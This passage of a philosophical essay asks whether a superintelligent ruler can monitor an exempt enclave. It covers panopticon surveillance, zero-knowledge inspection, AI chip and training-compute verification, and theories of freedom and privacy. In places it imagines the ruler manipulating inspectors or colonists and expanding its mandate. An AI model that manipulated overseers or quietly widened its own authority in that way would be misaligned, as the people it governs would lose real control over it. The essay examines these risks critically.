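Bostrom describes an arrangement that goes further than even a resident inspector. He calls it the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and multidirectional cameras. The tag continuously uploads encrypted sound and video, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" reviews it. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

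Bostrom's system includes some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and the system can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. AI and human supervisors also watch the freedom officers. The terms he chose, such as "freedom officers", are clearly ironic. He presents the system to show what intensive surveillance could look like if a very easy means of mass destruction appeared, and he does not recommend it.

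He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 is an assumption, not an estimate of today's cost. At that price, monitoring a colony of 50,000 would cost $7 million a year, and a village of 500 would cost $70,000. A ruler with the resources of a whole civilization could easily afford either sum, so the expense would not stop it from monitoring an enclave.

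The Panopticon also has a gap that is important for the high-technology enclave. It classifies what people do with their hands, but an AI could design a pathogen or train its successor while the person who started it is asleep. Even if everyone in the colony wore a camera around their neck, the ruler would still need to monitor what the chips were computing.

### Learning one fact and little else

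An inspector usually learns too much because checking one fact reveals others. Arms control has had this problem for decades. An inspector wants to look inside an object to confirm that it is a real nuclear warhead, but the owner cannot allow that without revealing the design.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their version uses neutrons instead of a computer to show that a submitted object matches a template. The template is a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile.

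1. The owner prepares two sets of detectors out of the inspector's sight. Each detector contains droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them, and bubbles can be counted by eye.
2. The owner adds bubbles to each detector in advance. The number is an agreed total minus the number that neutrons would add after passing through a genuine warhead at that position.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the template and which goes behind the submitted object.
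4. A machine sends the same quantity of neutrons through both.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector shows the agreed total, apart from random variation.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons at one position to make 300 bubbles. The owner starts that detector with 700. At a position where the warhead would produce 450, the owner starts with 550. Both end at about 1,000, so the inspector sees the same number everywhere and learns nothing about the shape of the warhead. If the submitted object produced 450 bubbles where there should be 300, the count would be 1,150. Random variation at this level is about 32 bubbles, the square root of 1,000, so a surplus of 150 would be obvious.

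The random choice in the third step deters the owner from cheating. Detectors prepared to suit a false object would give the wrong count behind the template, and the owner cannot know which set will go there. An owner who prepared one false set would have an even chance of being caught in each round, and about one chance in 1,000 of getting through ten. Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in simulations. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston built a working version and used it to compare arrangements of metal cubes.

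A ruler could use the same principle to confirm that a sealed DNA machine in the colony matches an approved model. But the method needs a template, and nobody has one for a pathogen that does not exist yet. Zero-knowledge comparison makes inspections of declared equipment much less revealing, but it does not help inspectors find undeclared equipment, such as a second machine in another building, which remains as hard to find as it was in Iraq.

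Andrew Trask and colleagues set out a more general approach in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). Structured transparency means arranging a flow of information so that people can use it for an agreed purpose and for nothing else. They divide the task into five parts, which a sealed sensor in a colony's laboratory can illustrate:

- Input privacy: the sensor examines the laboratory's records without showing them to the ruler.
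- Output privacy: the ruler cannot work backwards from the answer to the rest of the records.
- Input verification: the ruler can confirm that the records are genuine.
- Output verification: both sides can confirm that the sensor did the agreed calculation.
- Flow governance: both sides know who can change the question, and neither can change it alone.

The last two are the hardest with a superintelligent ruler, because human engineers could not be sure that a device it designed contains no hidden microphone. The obvious remedy is for the colonists to build the sensor from parts they understand and for the ruler to check it, because the ruler is much better at finding faults in a human design than humans are at finding faults in the ruler's.

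### Checking what chips are doing

Most methods for verifying AI computing are still proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. It adds that many of the technologies have not yet been built or properly tested.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is more specific about what a treaty would limit. It is meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence before people know how to do so safely, so it would forbid the kind of AI that rules the world in this thought experiment. But the ruler would face the same practical problem of finding out whether somebody is training a dangerous AI. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a little less than some leading models of 2025 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval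 and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. For models that already exist, the draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP, because nobody can recall weights that have spread.

Anyone may keep up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, without monitoring. In 2025 that many cost about $500,000, so few private individuals would ever reach the limit. A larger cluster must be in a declared building, where inspectors could use several kinds of evidence:

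- cameras that show signs of tampering, and inspectors on the site
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- devices on the chips themselves, possibly including a remote off switch
- the operator's declaration of what the chips have been doing, which inspectors can test by running some of the same work again

If none of this gives enough assurance, the chips stay off, and inspectors confirm this. A physical restriction can sometimes replace observation. With 2025 methods, training a model requires far faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables would largely prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. This is attractive for a colony because inspectors could check the cables without seeing the data.

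However, Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to tell whether someone is training a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. They were not very worried about the second problem because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much by themselves. They warn that once a finished model can cause a catastrophe, controls have to cover its use as well, and these would be more invasive. A colony that left with a copy of a powerful open-weight model would need such controls from its first day. The ruler would then want to know what the colonists were asking their AI to do, which could include answering medical questions and writing love letters.

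The checks also need better hardware than exists now. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that ideal on-chip safeguards would take two to five years to develop, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress. A ruler could probably develop them faster. Scher and colleagues' draft would let verifiers confirm how a chip is used without reading military secrets or users' data. It also allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites.

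Under the draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment that makes them, to countries that do not join. They could sell those countries other advanced chips only with permission. Non-members could still rent computing in monitored data centres, unless members banned that too. Members would promise to help, or at least not to hinder, reasonable efforts to prevent superintelligence in countries outside the treaty. Any unauthorised AI work above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. If sanctions failed, members could use other means to disrupt the work.

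A non-member therefore avoids routine inspection but is still subject to the ban. The treaty's members do not need to monitor its data centres closely because they intend to prevent it from having any that would require close monitoring. An enclave could be treated the same way, and these terms would be fairly generous for people who never wanted the chips.

### Giving up capability for privacy

A community with less dangerous equipment needs less monitoring. As with nuclear material, inspectors can visit less often when the harm would take longer to prepare. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s running efficiently would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI trained with that much compute would be dangerous, and that the ruler needs one day to analyse and respond.

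| Chips the colony keeps | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Longest safe interval between visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | Under 11 days |
| 100 | 117 days | Under 116 days |
| 16 | 2 years | Just under 2 years |

The colony could exchange 984 chips for about 33 fewer inspections a year. The exchange is only good for as long as the chips remain equally weak, and they won't if people keep finding cheaper ways to train AI. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, a limit of M chips has to fall to

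M / r^t

after t years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues use the common estimate that r is about 3.

| Years since the limit was set | Time for 16 chips to match the original danger | Chips that would still take 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 12 weeks | 1.8 |
| 3 | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3 days | 0.07 |

The limit drops below one chip after two and a half years. With the lowest of the published rates, 2.1, this takes 3.7 years, and with the highest, 60, it takes about eight months. Scher and colleagues recognise that ordinary home computers would eventually be dangerous, but they doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps, so a single discovery could suddenly make a safe limit unsafe. They cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the computation needed by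 a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of average progress.

For this reason the draft restricts research as well as chips. To verify the restriction, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. The draft describes this as feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. In a colony of 50,000 people, it might mean questioning a few dozen engineers about their ideas, and some of them would resent that more than a camera in the server room.

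The limit has to fall only as fast as the colonists learn better methods. A ruler that made most of the discoveries could therefore keep them secret and leave the limit unchanged for much longer, an option the treaty's members lack. The colonists would keep their chips and their privacy, but they would not have the ruler's discoveries. The ruler still could not be sure how fast they were learning on their own, and would have to revise the limit from time to time.

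A few checks seem to be enough for the low-technology enclave. Its people want no AI chips or DNA machines, so checking what enters the village would deprive them of little. Satellites would detect an enrichment plant, and an initial inventory, like the one in the revised small quantities protocol, would confirm that nobody had brought a laboratory. These measures would not reveal nerve gas in a barn, but air sensors in the nearest town could give warning of it without anyone entering the village.

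The high-technology enclave has a choice. If it keeps 1,000 chips and its own laboratories, border monitoring and rare visits won't be enough, and the ruler would need continuous checks on the chips and sealed sensors on the DNA machines. If it gives up all but a few chips and buys its DNA from outside, a monitored border and occasional inspections might be enough, with a limit on chips that both sides review each year. It could still rent computing power from outside. Scher and colleagues think owners of small clusters could move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely without much burden, since many companies already work that way. The colonists may find it a greater burden, because although the ruler would be less present inside their borders, they would depend on it more, and it could cut them off whenever it liked.

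### Three plans for a world with exceptions

Several writers have designed a central power that leaves some room for people who want to live differently, but they disagree sharply about what it should monitor.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AI Nanny in a 2012 article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to powerful surveillance systems worldwide and a large force of robots. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its mission, including more intelligent AI, and would hand over power within 200 years. Goertzel wanted it to avoid any action that a strong majority of humanity would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. This rule protects majorities, so it would give no special protection to a village of 500 that objected to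 the cameras.

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) is a thought experiment about political tolerance in which people who disagree about how to live settle separate islands and run them by their own rules. A central government stops the islands from attacking one another and deals with harms that cross between them, such as pollution. It also protects everyone's right to leave and ensures that children learn about the alternatives. Those last two duties would require it to enter an island, but not to supervise the island's religion or marriages. The islands are safe neighbours mainly because their dangerous acts are visible. Alexander was writing about incompatible values and did not design a way to detect a hidden weapon.

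In *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, Kaarel Hänni opposes starting a "foom" (slang for an AI improving itself very quickly), but asks anyone who starts one to let each living person move to a galaxy without advanced AI. Settlers would wake on a planet as similar as possible to Earth before advanced AI. Nothing in the rest of the universe could affect them, perhaps because the expansion of space had carried their galaxy out of reach.

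The only AI among the settlers would enforce the ban on AI. It would do nothing if they were about to kill themselves with engineered pathogens, became fascists, or practiced torture on a vast scale. Hänni considers additions such as textbooks, a way to avoid death, and AIs that act as wardens of a democratic system. He is wary of all of them because each would greatly change human life, and he asks what the wardens should do if people wanted to change the system.

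| Plan | What the central power watches | What it stops | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Everyone, worldwide | Dangerous technology and more intelligent AI | Ordinary life that does not conflict with its goals |
| Archipelago | Relations between islands, and whether people can leave | War, pollution and captivity | Each island's own laws and customs |
| AI-free galaxy | Whatever might become an AI | Advanced AI | Plagues, tyranny and torture |

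Hänni's enforcer has the narrowest purpose of the three, but it might not need the least information. It would probably have to stay more capable than the settlers forever and recognise any form of AI they invented. Hänni admits that it would have to make many subtle decisions, for example about people who gradually replace parts of their brains with machines. An enforcer able to make those decisions would have a great deal of information about the settlers' minds.

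Hänni's plan can tolerate plagues because no germ could leave the galaxy, but a ruler could not rely on distance to contain germs from a colony in Oregon. The ban on AI would also serve a different purpose, since Hänni wants to protect the settlers' way of life from AI, whereas the ruler wants to protect everybody else from the colony's AI.

### When a security sensor reveals abuse

A sensor that the ruler installs for one purpose may also serve another. Suppose the ruler has promised to act only on threats to outsiders, and it puts cameras in the colony to look for pathogens. If one of them records a man beating a child in the room next to the laboratory, the ruler will have seen abuse that it promised not to act on.

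Yudkowsky would not have wanted it to keep that promise. He considered his "evil polis", with its trillions of tortured victims, a worse moral problem than war between communities. He allowed that communities might run their own virtual operating systems on top of the Sysop. But if one of these let a resident create and abuse another mind, the Sysop would step in, whereas Hänni's enforcer would see the abuse and not intervene.

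A ruler has sound reasons to ignore wrongs it was not looking for. If it punished every wrong that its sensors revealed, people with anything to hide would resist them, and outsiders would lose the protection that justified the sensors. Bostrom says that his argument for preventive policing supports only a capacity to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of. Nearly everyone disapproves of torturing children, but outsiders might also disapprove of a colony's polygamy, its drugs or its schools. Trask and colleagues describe a "copy problem", in which people lose control over information once someone else has a copy of it. If a ruler had footage of everything, only its own promise would stop it from using the footage for something new.

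A ruler that watched a child being beaten every day and did nothing would not be benevolent in any ordinary sense. It could avoid witnessing abuse by installing sensors that test DNA for one thing and detect nothing else, but it would then have chosen not to know. That choice is easier to defend if the ruler has no particular reason to suspect abuse than if people who escaped the colony have reported it.

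It would probably be better for the ruler and the colony to agree on a short public list of wrongs, such as torture, slavery and holding people captive, before any monitors are installed. The ruler would act on those wrongs however it learned of them and disregard everything else. The colony would know what it was accepting, and the list would be hard to extend if both sides had to consent.

A sealed device could even enforce part of the list. Each resident might have a private way to tell the ruler that they want to leave. This would reveal almost nothing about anyone who wanted to stay, and would help most adults held against their will. It would not help small children, or a mind created on a computer and given no way to ask. Limits on chips would reduce how many such minds could be harmed, since nobody can run trillions of victims on 16 H100s, although even one chip might hold a few.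 Those limits would do nothing for children in the village, because a cruel parent needs no technology. Border monitoring is enough to protect outsiders, but it would never show the ruler the inside of a house.

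## Whether being monitored already ends the exemption

A colony that accepts sealed sensors and a limit on its chips may feel that it has already given in to the ruler. Its people could argue as follows:

1. A community is exempt from the ruler only if it is outside the ruler's power.
2. A ruler that watches a community and is ready to intervene has that community in its power.
3. A monitored enclave is therefore not exempt.

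The opening premise is too strong as a general rule, because a community can be within reach of a ruler's power without being governed by it. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, American satellites pass over it every day, and the United States could occupy it without much difficulty. But the United States does not govern Costa Rica, which passes its own laws and runs its own courts.

The premise is more plausible for people who wanted more than a government of their own. They might want to be left alone by the ruler, to have no master, to live unobserved, or to keep their community apart for political or religious reasons. Monitoring affects each of these wishes differently.

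### Being left alone

In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described negative liberty as the area within which a person can act without obstruction by others. Someone who wants only negative liberty seems to have no complaint about a camera that never leads anyone to interfere, because they can do whatever they could have done without it.

Yudkowsky's invisible Sysop, which does nothing until a resident aims a laser at a neighbour's house, suits such a person well. Yudkowsky suggested it to reduce the frustration of people who hate Sysops. Berlin would count the blocked laser as a loss of liberty, but almost every government imposes that loss.

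However, Berlin later compared freedom to the number of doors open to a person, whether or not the person walks through them. On that view, the laser is a closed door even for a resident who never thinks of using one. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the negative account, also count the combinations of actions open to a person. A colonist might be free to grow bacteria, and free to turn every visitor away, but not to do both. Monitoring that never leads to action therefore takes away a little freedom, though probably not much that a peaceful colonist would miss.

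Real sensors would intrude more, because someone has to check their false alarms. At 37 false alarms a year, someone would visit the colony about every ten days, which is clearly interference.

### Having no master

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a person can be unfree even if nobody ever interferes with them. *Digital Domination* (2025) sets out an early version of his definition, in which one person dominates another to the extent that the first can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices the other is in a position to make. By this definition, even a kind master dominates a slave. Pettit's remedy is "antipower", which gives people some power over those who govern them.

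By this standard, the exemption was void before anyone installed a sensor. The ruler could send its machines into the farming village tomorrow, with or without cameras there, and only its own restraint prevents it.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's definition to a benevolent superintelligence. He begins with a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow answers that even a pet with the run of the house is free only for as long as its owner likes. He considers several ways in which an AI's friendliness might solve this:

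- The AI might interfere only for people's own good. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator.
- It might ask people what they want and then carry it out. But power is compatible with liberty only if it is "hostage to reason", which means that citizens can check it when its reasons do not convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.
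- Its design might make it unable to want to harm anyone. Sparrow grants that this might preserve freedom, but doubts that anybody could impose such a limit. An AI with a fixed idea of human interests might also come to disagree with humans about what those interests are.

He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. He writes that looking into a superintelligence's cameras is unlikely to reassure anyone that they are its equal.

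Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider doing AI research at all, but that can't help an enclave once a ruler exists. His argument also implies that the refusers are no more dominated than the ruler's happiest citizens. Only a colony that could fight off the ruler would be free of domination, so an enclave can't escape it by negotiating for fewer sensors. If a colony could fight off the ruler, there would no longer be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

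Sensors can make a ruler's domination of an exempt community worse. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, notes that Pettit allows for degrees of non-domination, in both intensity and extent. A ruler that cannot see into a village could still destroy it, but would need sensors in the houses to punish one farmer for a prayer. The ruler could install sensors later, but the villagers might notice, and it would have to break its promise publicly.

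Luck replies to Sparrow by asking whether people should also want God not to exist. Nobody could overthrow an all-powerful God or look such a being in the eye as an equal, so a perfectly good God would dominate everyone too. Luck thinks people who would welcome such a God should give up the idea that they want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a future in which humans grow decadent and decide to exterminate alien civilizations to protect their luxuries. If their AI cannot act against human interests, the aliens die. Luck thinks an AI that stops the attack is clearly better, even though it dominates humanity.

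Luck would therefore settle for "optimal" freedom, under a power that leaves people as free as it can and interferes only when interfering is right. He applies the same reasoning to terrorist organisations and rogue nations. If uncontrolled interference is the only way to stop a group from committing an atrocity, others arguably should dominate that group. He adds that preventing an unjust harm does not always justify interfering. In his example, an outsider should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child slightly too harshly.

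This is a reasonable defence of monitoring a dangerous laboratory, but it concedes the refusers' point. Luck argues that some domination is justified, not that people living under it are exempt from it. He also isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, call his approach highly problematic if people understand how such an AI works, and even more so if they don't. The colonists don't understand it, so they could not easily tell a ruler that dominates them rightly from one that only pretends to.

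### Living unobserved

Philosophers disagree about when a person loses privacy. On the control account, privacy is control over information about oneself. On the access account, people lose privacy only when somebody gets the information. Kevin Macnish defended the access account in a 2018 article about mass surveillance. He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and coming back to find it on a stranger's table. If she has not opened it, he has lost control of it but, in his view, has not lost privacy.

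Leonhard Menges, who defends the control account, agrees about the diary but for a different reason. He thinks a person loses privacy when information about them flows to others and they are not the right kind of source for that flow, and no information flows while the diary stays shut. Other defenders of control think the stranger already wrongs the owner by being able to read the diary whenever she likes. They object to a power that nobody has used, much as Pettit does in his account of freedom.

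A colony that accepts the access account should be satisfied with a sealed sensor, because the laboratory's records never reach the ruler. If the colony cares about control, it would also insist that the ruler, acting alone, cannot open the sensor or change what it tests for.

It is also unclear whether observation by a machine counts as monitoring. In 2005 the judge Richard Posner defended American surveillance programmes on the ground that computers sift the data first and are not sentient. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon relies partly on the same reassurance, since a human officer sees only what the AI has flagged. But the colonists have refused the machine itself, so a promise that no human will look does not address their objection.

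Posner's reason is also weaker when the computer is a superintelligence. A keyword-search program understands nothing about the people it searches, but the ruler would understand a love letter, remember it, and be able to use it, whether or not it has feelings. People who dislike being observed because of what the observer may think of them or do to them would therefore have reason to object even if the ruler isn't conscious. Consciousness would matter to people who dislike the idea of another mind experiencing their private moments, but nobody knows whether the ruler would have it.

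The ruler might also learn private things without looking. Yudkowsky described a "Bayesian Boundary", past which an AI understands people so well that it can anticipate anything its programmers might tell it, so hearing them speak gives it almost no new information. A ruler that understood the colonists equally well could guess much of what they say about their marriages or their faith from their trade records and whatever they wrote before they left. It could not infer this way whether somebody has a vial in the freezer. This is bad for privacy, because the ruler would still need sensors to find dangers and might learn intimate facts that it has no business knowing even without them.

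### Living apart

Some communities would object to a sensor even if it revealed nothing. Minnesota law required slow vehicles to display an orange triangle, but in the 1980s members of a strict Amish group refused to put it on their buggies because they regarded it as a loud and worldly symbol. The state had a safety interest, since slow buggies endanger other drivers. In 1990 its supreme court allowed the group to use white reflective tape and a red lantern instead, because the state had not shown that these were less safe.

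A farming sect might feel the same way about the ruler's machines. If its members believe that the ruler is an idol, a device in the barn will offend them even if it sends a single bit a year. Zero-knowledge proofs and blurred faces do not address this complaint, because the members object to the machine's presence. Like the reflective tape, the remedy has to keep outsiders safe by a means the community can accept. For a village, air sensors in the nearest town might be enough. If a colony with its own laboratories held such a belief, there might be no acceptable substitute for on-site monitoring, in which case monitoring would end the exemption for its members.

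A community that wants self-government has a different worry, which Rost (2026) discusses in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* under subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level that can make them effectively. If only effectiveness mattered, a superintelligence should decide nearly everything, because it would decide better. But subsidiarity also protects self-determination, and communities may legitimately prefer to decide for themselves even when someone else would decide better.

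A sensor that looks for plagues makes no decisions for the colonists, but its job could grow. Rost describes three ways in which a limited mandate expands. Legislatures give the AI more tasks because it did the last one well. In an emergency, the AI acts beyond its mandate, and people approve afterwards because it worked. And the boundaries between tasks are vague. Suppose a sensor in the colony detects poison in the water. The colonists would be foolish not to ask the ruler to keep checking the water, and next year they might ask it to check the food too. After twenty sensible requests, they might have little left to govern, even though the ruler had never broken a promise.

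### What people do when they know they are watched

Monitoring can also change what people do before anybody acts on the information collected. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Penney (*Chilling Effects*, 2016) studied whether people then read less about subjects that might look suspicious. He took keywords from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media and tracked visits to matching Wikipedia articles.

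*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in the Wikipedia community's newspaper, The Signpost, describes the 48 articles Penney studied, including those on dirty bombs and suicide attacks. They had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney also surveyed 415 people online about how sensitive they found each topic, for example whether they would delete their browser history after reading about it.

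A simple comparison of the average before and after June 2013 could mislead, because traffic might have been falling anyway. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line to the months before the event and another to the months after it. In its basic form, the model is

V = a + bt + cD + dD(t − t₀)

Here V is the number of views in month t, and t₀ is the month of the event. D is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The earlier trend is b, the sudden jump is c, and the change in the trend is d. If surveillance frightens readers away at once, c is negative, and if the fear also grows over time, d is negative too.

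The Signpost reports an immediate drop in traffic of more than 30 per cent. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow, puts the drop at nearly 30 per cent and adds that traffic fell further for the topics the survey rated most sensitive. AzVision's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations* reports a much smaller drop for articles on American security forces, which readers presumably considered safer. This difference makes it less likely that readers were simply losing interest in Wikipedia.

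The study also seemed to find a decline that continued long after the first shock, but this result is weaker. The Signpost points out that Penney's data covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That gradual move could easily produce a falling trend, although it would not explain a sudden drop in a single month. Motherboard's *Snowden's surveillance leaks made people less likely to read about surveillance* cautions that many other things can influence what people do online.

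Other researchers found smaller effects. One study found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent. Penney also describes a study by Sören Preibusch of Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity. Preibusch found that people changed their behaviour immediately after the revelations, but that the change soon faded. In a 2013 experiment on embarrassing disclosures, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little evidence of a chilling effect, though their participants had partly chosen their own exposure. In a 2024 experiment, Kiley Seymour and colleagues found that people who knew they were being filmed became aware of faces faster than people who were not being filmed. This suggests that being watched affects even processes that people don't control, but noticing a face sooner isn't obviously an injury.

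Surveillance therefore probably discourages some lawful behaviour, at least for a while, though nobody knows how much. Nearly all the readers it discouraged must have been harmless. In a colony, one such reader might be a doctor who stops reading about anthrax because she doesn't want to explain herself. Berlin's account would not count this loss, because nobody stopped her from reading.

An invisible Sysop would avoid the chill, since people cannot react to monitoring they do not know about. But a ruler that hid its sensors would be deceiving people who had refused it, and if they ever found one, they might never believe its promises again. Because the chill depends on what people believe, colonists who suspected secret monitoring could be just as cautious in an enclave with no sensors. An agreed sensor they had built themselves might even frighten them less than a promise they could not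 check.

### The God Machine

In *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine* (2012), Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a computer that reads everyone's thoughts but hardly ever intervenes. If someone is about to decide to commit murder or some other grave wrong, the God Machine changes the intention before the person notices. It ignores lesser wrongs, such as ordinary lies. Someone who would never have chosen to murder anyone lives exactly as they would have without the machine.

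The philosopher John Harris objected that such a machine destroys freedom. He thinks being good means choosing, for reasons, not to do wrong, so a person who cannot decide to do wrong is not good. Persson and Savulescu (2016) replied in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that the machine would leave people a great deal of freedom, and that sparing victims harm justifies the loss of the rest.

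Sparrow used Pettit's idea of freedom to criticise the God Machine years before he applied it to friendly AI. In *Better living through chemistry*, he argued that people may be unfree under the machine even though it intervenes only when they choose to act immorally. He conceded that such a loss of freedom might be justified in theory, but he expected people to use any real technology for shaping behaviour more for ill than for good.

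Harris's objection is weaker against a ruler that blocks actions and leaves decisions alone. The man with the laser can still decide to fire it; he gets an error message, and afterwards he knows what he tried to do. But the ruler can limit itself to blocking actions only when it has enough warning. If a plot takes months, the ruler can wait until somebody buys equipment. If a colonist could release a finished plague a minute after deciding to, only a machine that read intentions could stop it in time. A colony that wants to keep its thoughts private therefore has a good reason not to own anything that works so quickly.

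Somebody could also consent to a God Machine, as Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast. An enclave has refused that consent, so the ruler could justify the machine only by the protection it gives to others. That justification would limit the machine to threats against outsiders, and the limit might be hard to maintain. Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, ask whether an AI that is reliably aligned with human values will eventually have to police them. They write that people want machines that are "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman" for safety's sake. Such a machine would notice many wrongs in an enclave that posed no threat to outsiders.

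### Constraining the monitor

If the colonists object mainly to the ruler seeing them, it could let people monitor them instead. Inspectors from another enclave could visit the laboratories and report only the answers to agreed questions. But humans are slower. Suppose they need two weeks to analyse what they find, and the ruler then needs a day to respond. In the earlier illustration, a colony with 100 H100 chips would need 117 days to train a dangerous AI, so inspectors would have to visit at least every 102 days. A colony with 1,000 chips would need only 12 days, so human inspectors would always be too late. Human monitors are therefore practical mainly for colonies that give up most of their chips.

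The gap in intelligence also weakens this remedy. A superintelligence might infer what the inspectors had seen from their behavior after they returned, or persuade them to tell it. But it would still need some effort to learn what a camera would have shown it directly.

Publishing the triggers for inspection addresses a different complaint, that the ruler may interfere whenever it likes. If inspectors may enter only after a sensor detects a listed DNA sequence, the colonists know what they can safely do, and the doctor can read about anthrax. Ordinary people could notice inspectors arriving without a trigger. But they could not easily tell whether the ruler had caused the trigger, for example by persuading a colonist to order a listed sequence. Such a rule would restrain a ruler that acts openly much better than one that manipulates people.

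Pettit's answer to domination is a right to contest decisions, and Rost explains why a superintelligence undermines it. A central bank may be hard to understand, but a legislature can still question and replace its officials, so one check works when another fails. Citizens may be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning, judge its answers or enforce a penalty, all because they cannot evaluate it independently. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't follow because they lack the tools from reasoning that no human mind could follow. Better tools would solve only the first problem. Even for an AI much more limited than the ruler, with a narrow mandate and a legal procedure for dismissing it, Rost finds that non-domination calls for new theory rather than better institutions.

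Being heard might also achieve little. A ruler that had passed Yudkowsky's Bayesian Boundary would know the colonists' objections before they made them. Yudkowsky thought that a friendly AI would act on anything people would have told it for good reasons, without needing to hear it from them. This might lead to good decisions, but it would not satisfy people who want their consent to make a difference.

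A veto requires no argument, so the gap in intelligence between the colonists and the ruler weakens it less than it weakens a debate. The sensors could switch off every year unless the colonists voted to renew them, much like the periodic reauthorization in Rost's model. To protect outsiders, the colonists would have to give up their dangerous equipment before the sensors switched off. Otherwise they could do what North Korea did when it left a treaty, and keep the equipment while ending the monitoring. The veto would still be real, since the colonists could end the monitoring by giving up the equipment that made it necessary, but it would work only if the ruler respected it. Rost notes that a sufficiently capable AI might accept correction because it sees for itself that keeping people's trust helps it govern well, but the colonists could only hope for this.

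Finally, the enclave could inspect the ruler. This would answer the complaint about status, since each side would then inspect the other. It could also be useful in practice, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that a checker with modest computing power can verify a very wide class of mathematical claims, even when they come from a deceiver with unlimited computing power. The ruler could therefore prove to the colonists that a certain program, run on a certain input, gives a certain result. It could not use this method to prove that it had no other sensors or that it meant well, because those are not mathematical claims.

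Another superintelligence could question the ruler on equal terms, and Rost suggests that several systems checking one another might reduce some of these problems. But the colonists would have little reason to trust a system that the ruler had built and could switch off. If the ruler could not switch it off, the world would no longer have a single ruler, and the problem Yudkowsky illustrates with a deck of cards would return.

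### What a monitored enclave keeps

People commonly speak of exemptions that cover only some things. Since 1965, self-employed members of certain American religious groups, including the Amish, have been able to opt out of Social Security taxes if they give up the benefits. They still have to obey the criminal law, but people regard their exemption as real.

India's treatment of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, comes closer to an enclave. India claims the island and forbids anyone to approach it. Officials observe the islanders from boats and aircraft, and in 2011 census workers counted 15 of them from a distance. India did not prosecute any islanders for killing two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018. It could easily overpower the people it is watching, yet they live almost entirely by their own rules. By Pettit's standard, India dominates them completely, but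 they would lose a great deal if it began to govern them.

An enclave with border monitoring and sealed sensors could likewise keep:

- its own laws, courts and leaders, apart from the few rules that protect outsiders and any list of grave wrongs that it has agreed with the ruler
- its religion, language, schools and customs
- the right to refuse the ruler's medicine, upgrades and advice, and to make mistakes that harm only those who choose them
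- private conversations and homes, so far as the ruler does not infer what happens in them
- the power to decide who may join, and to renegotiate its terms when it gives up dangerous equipment

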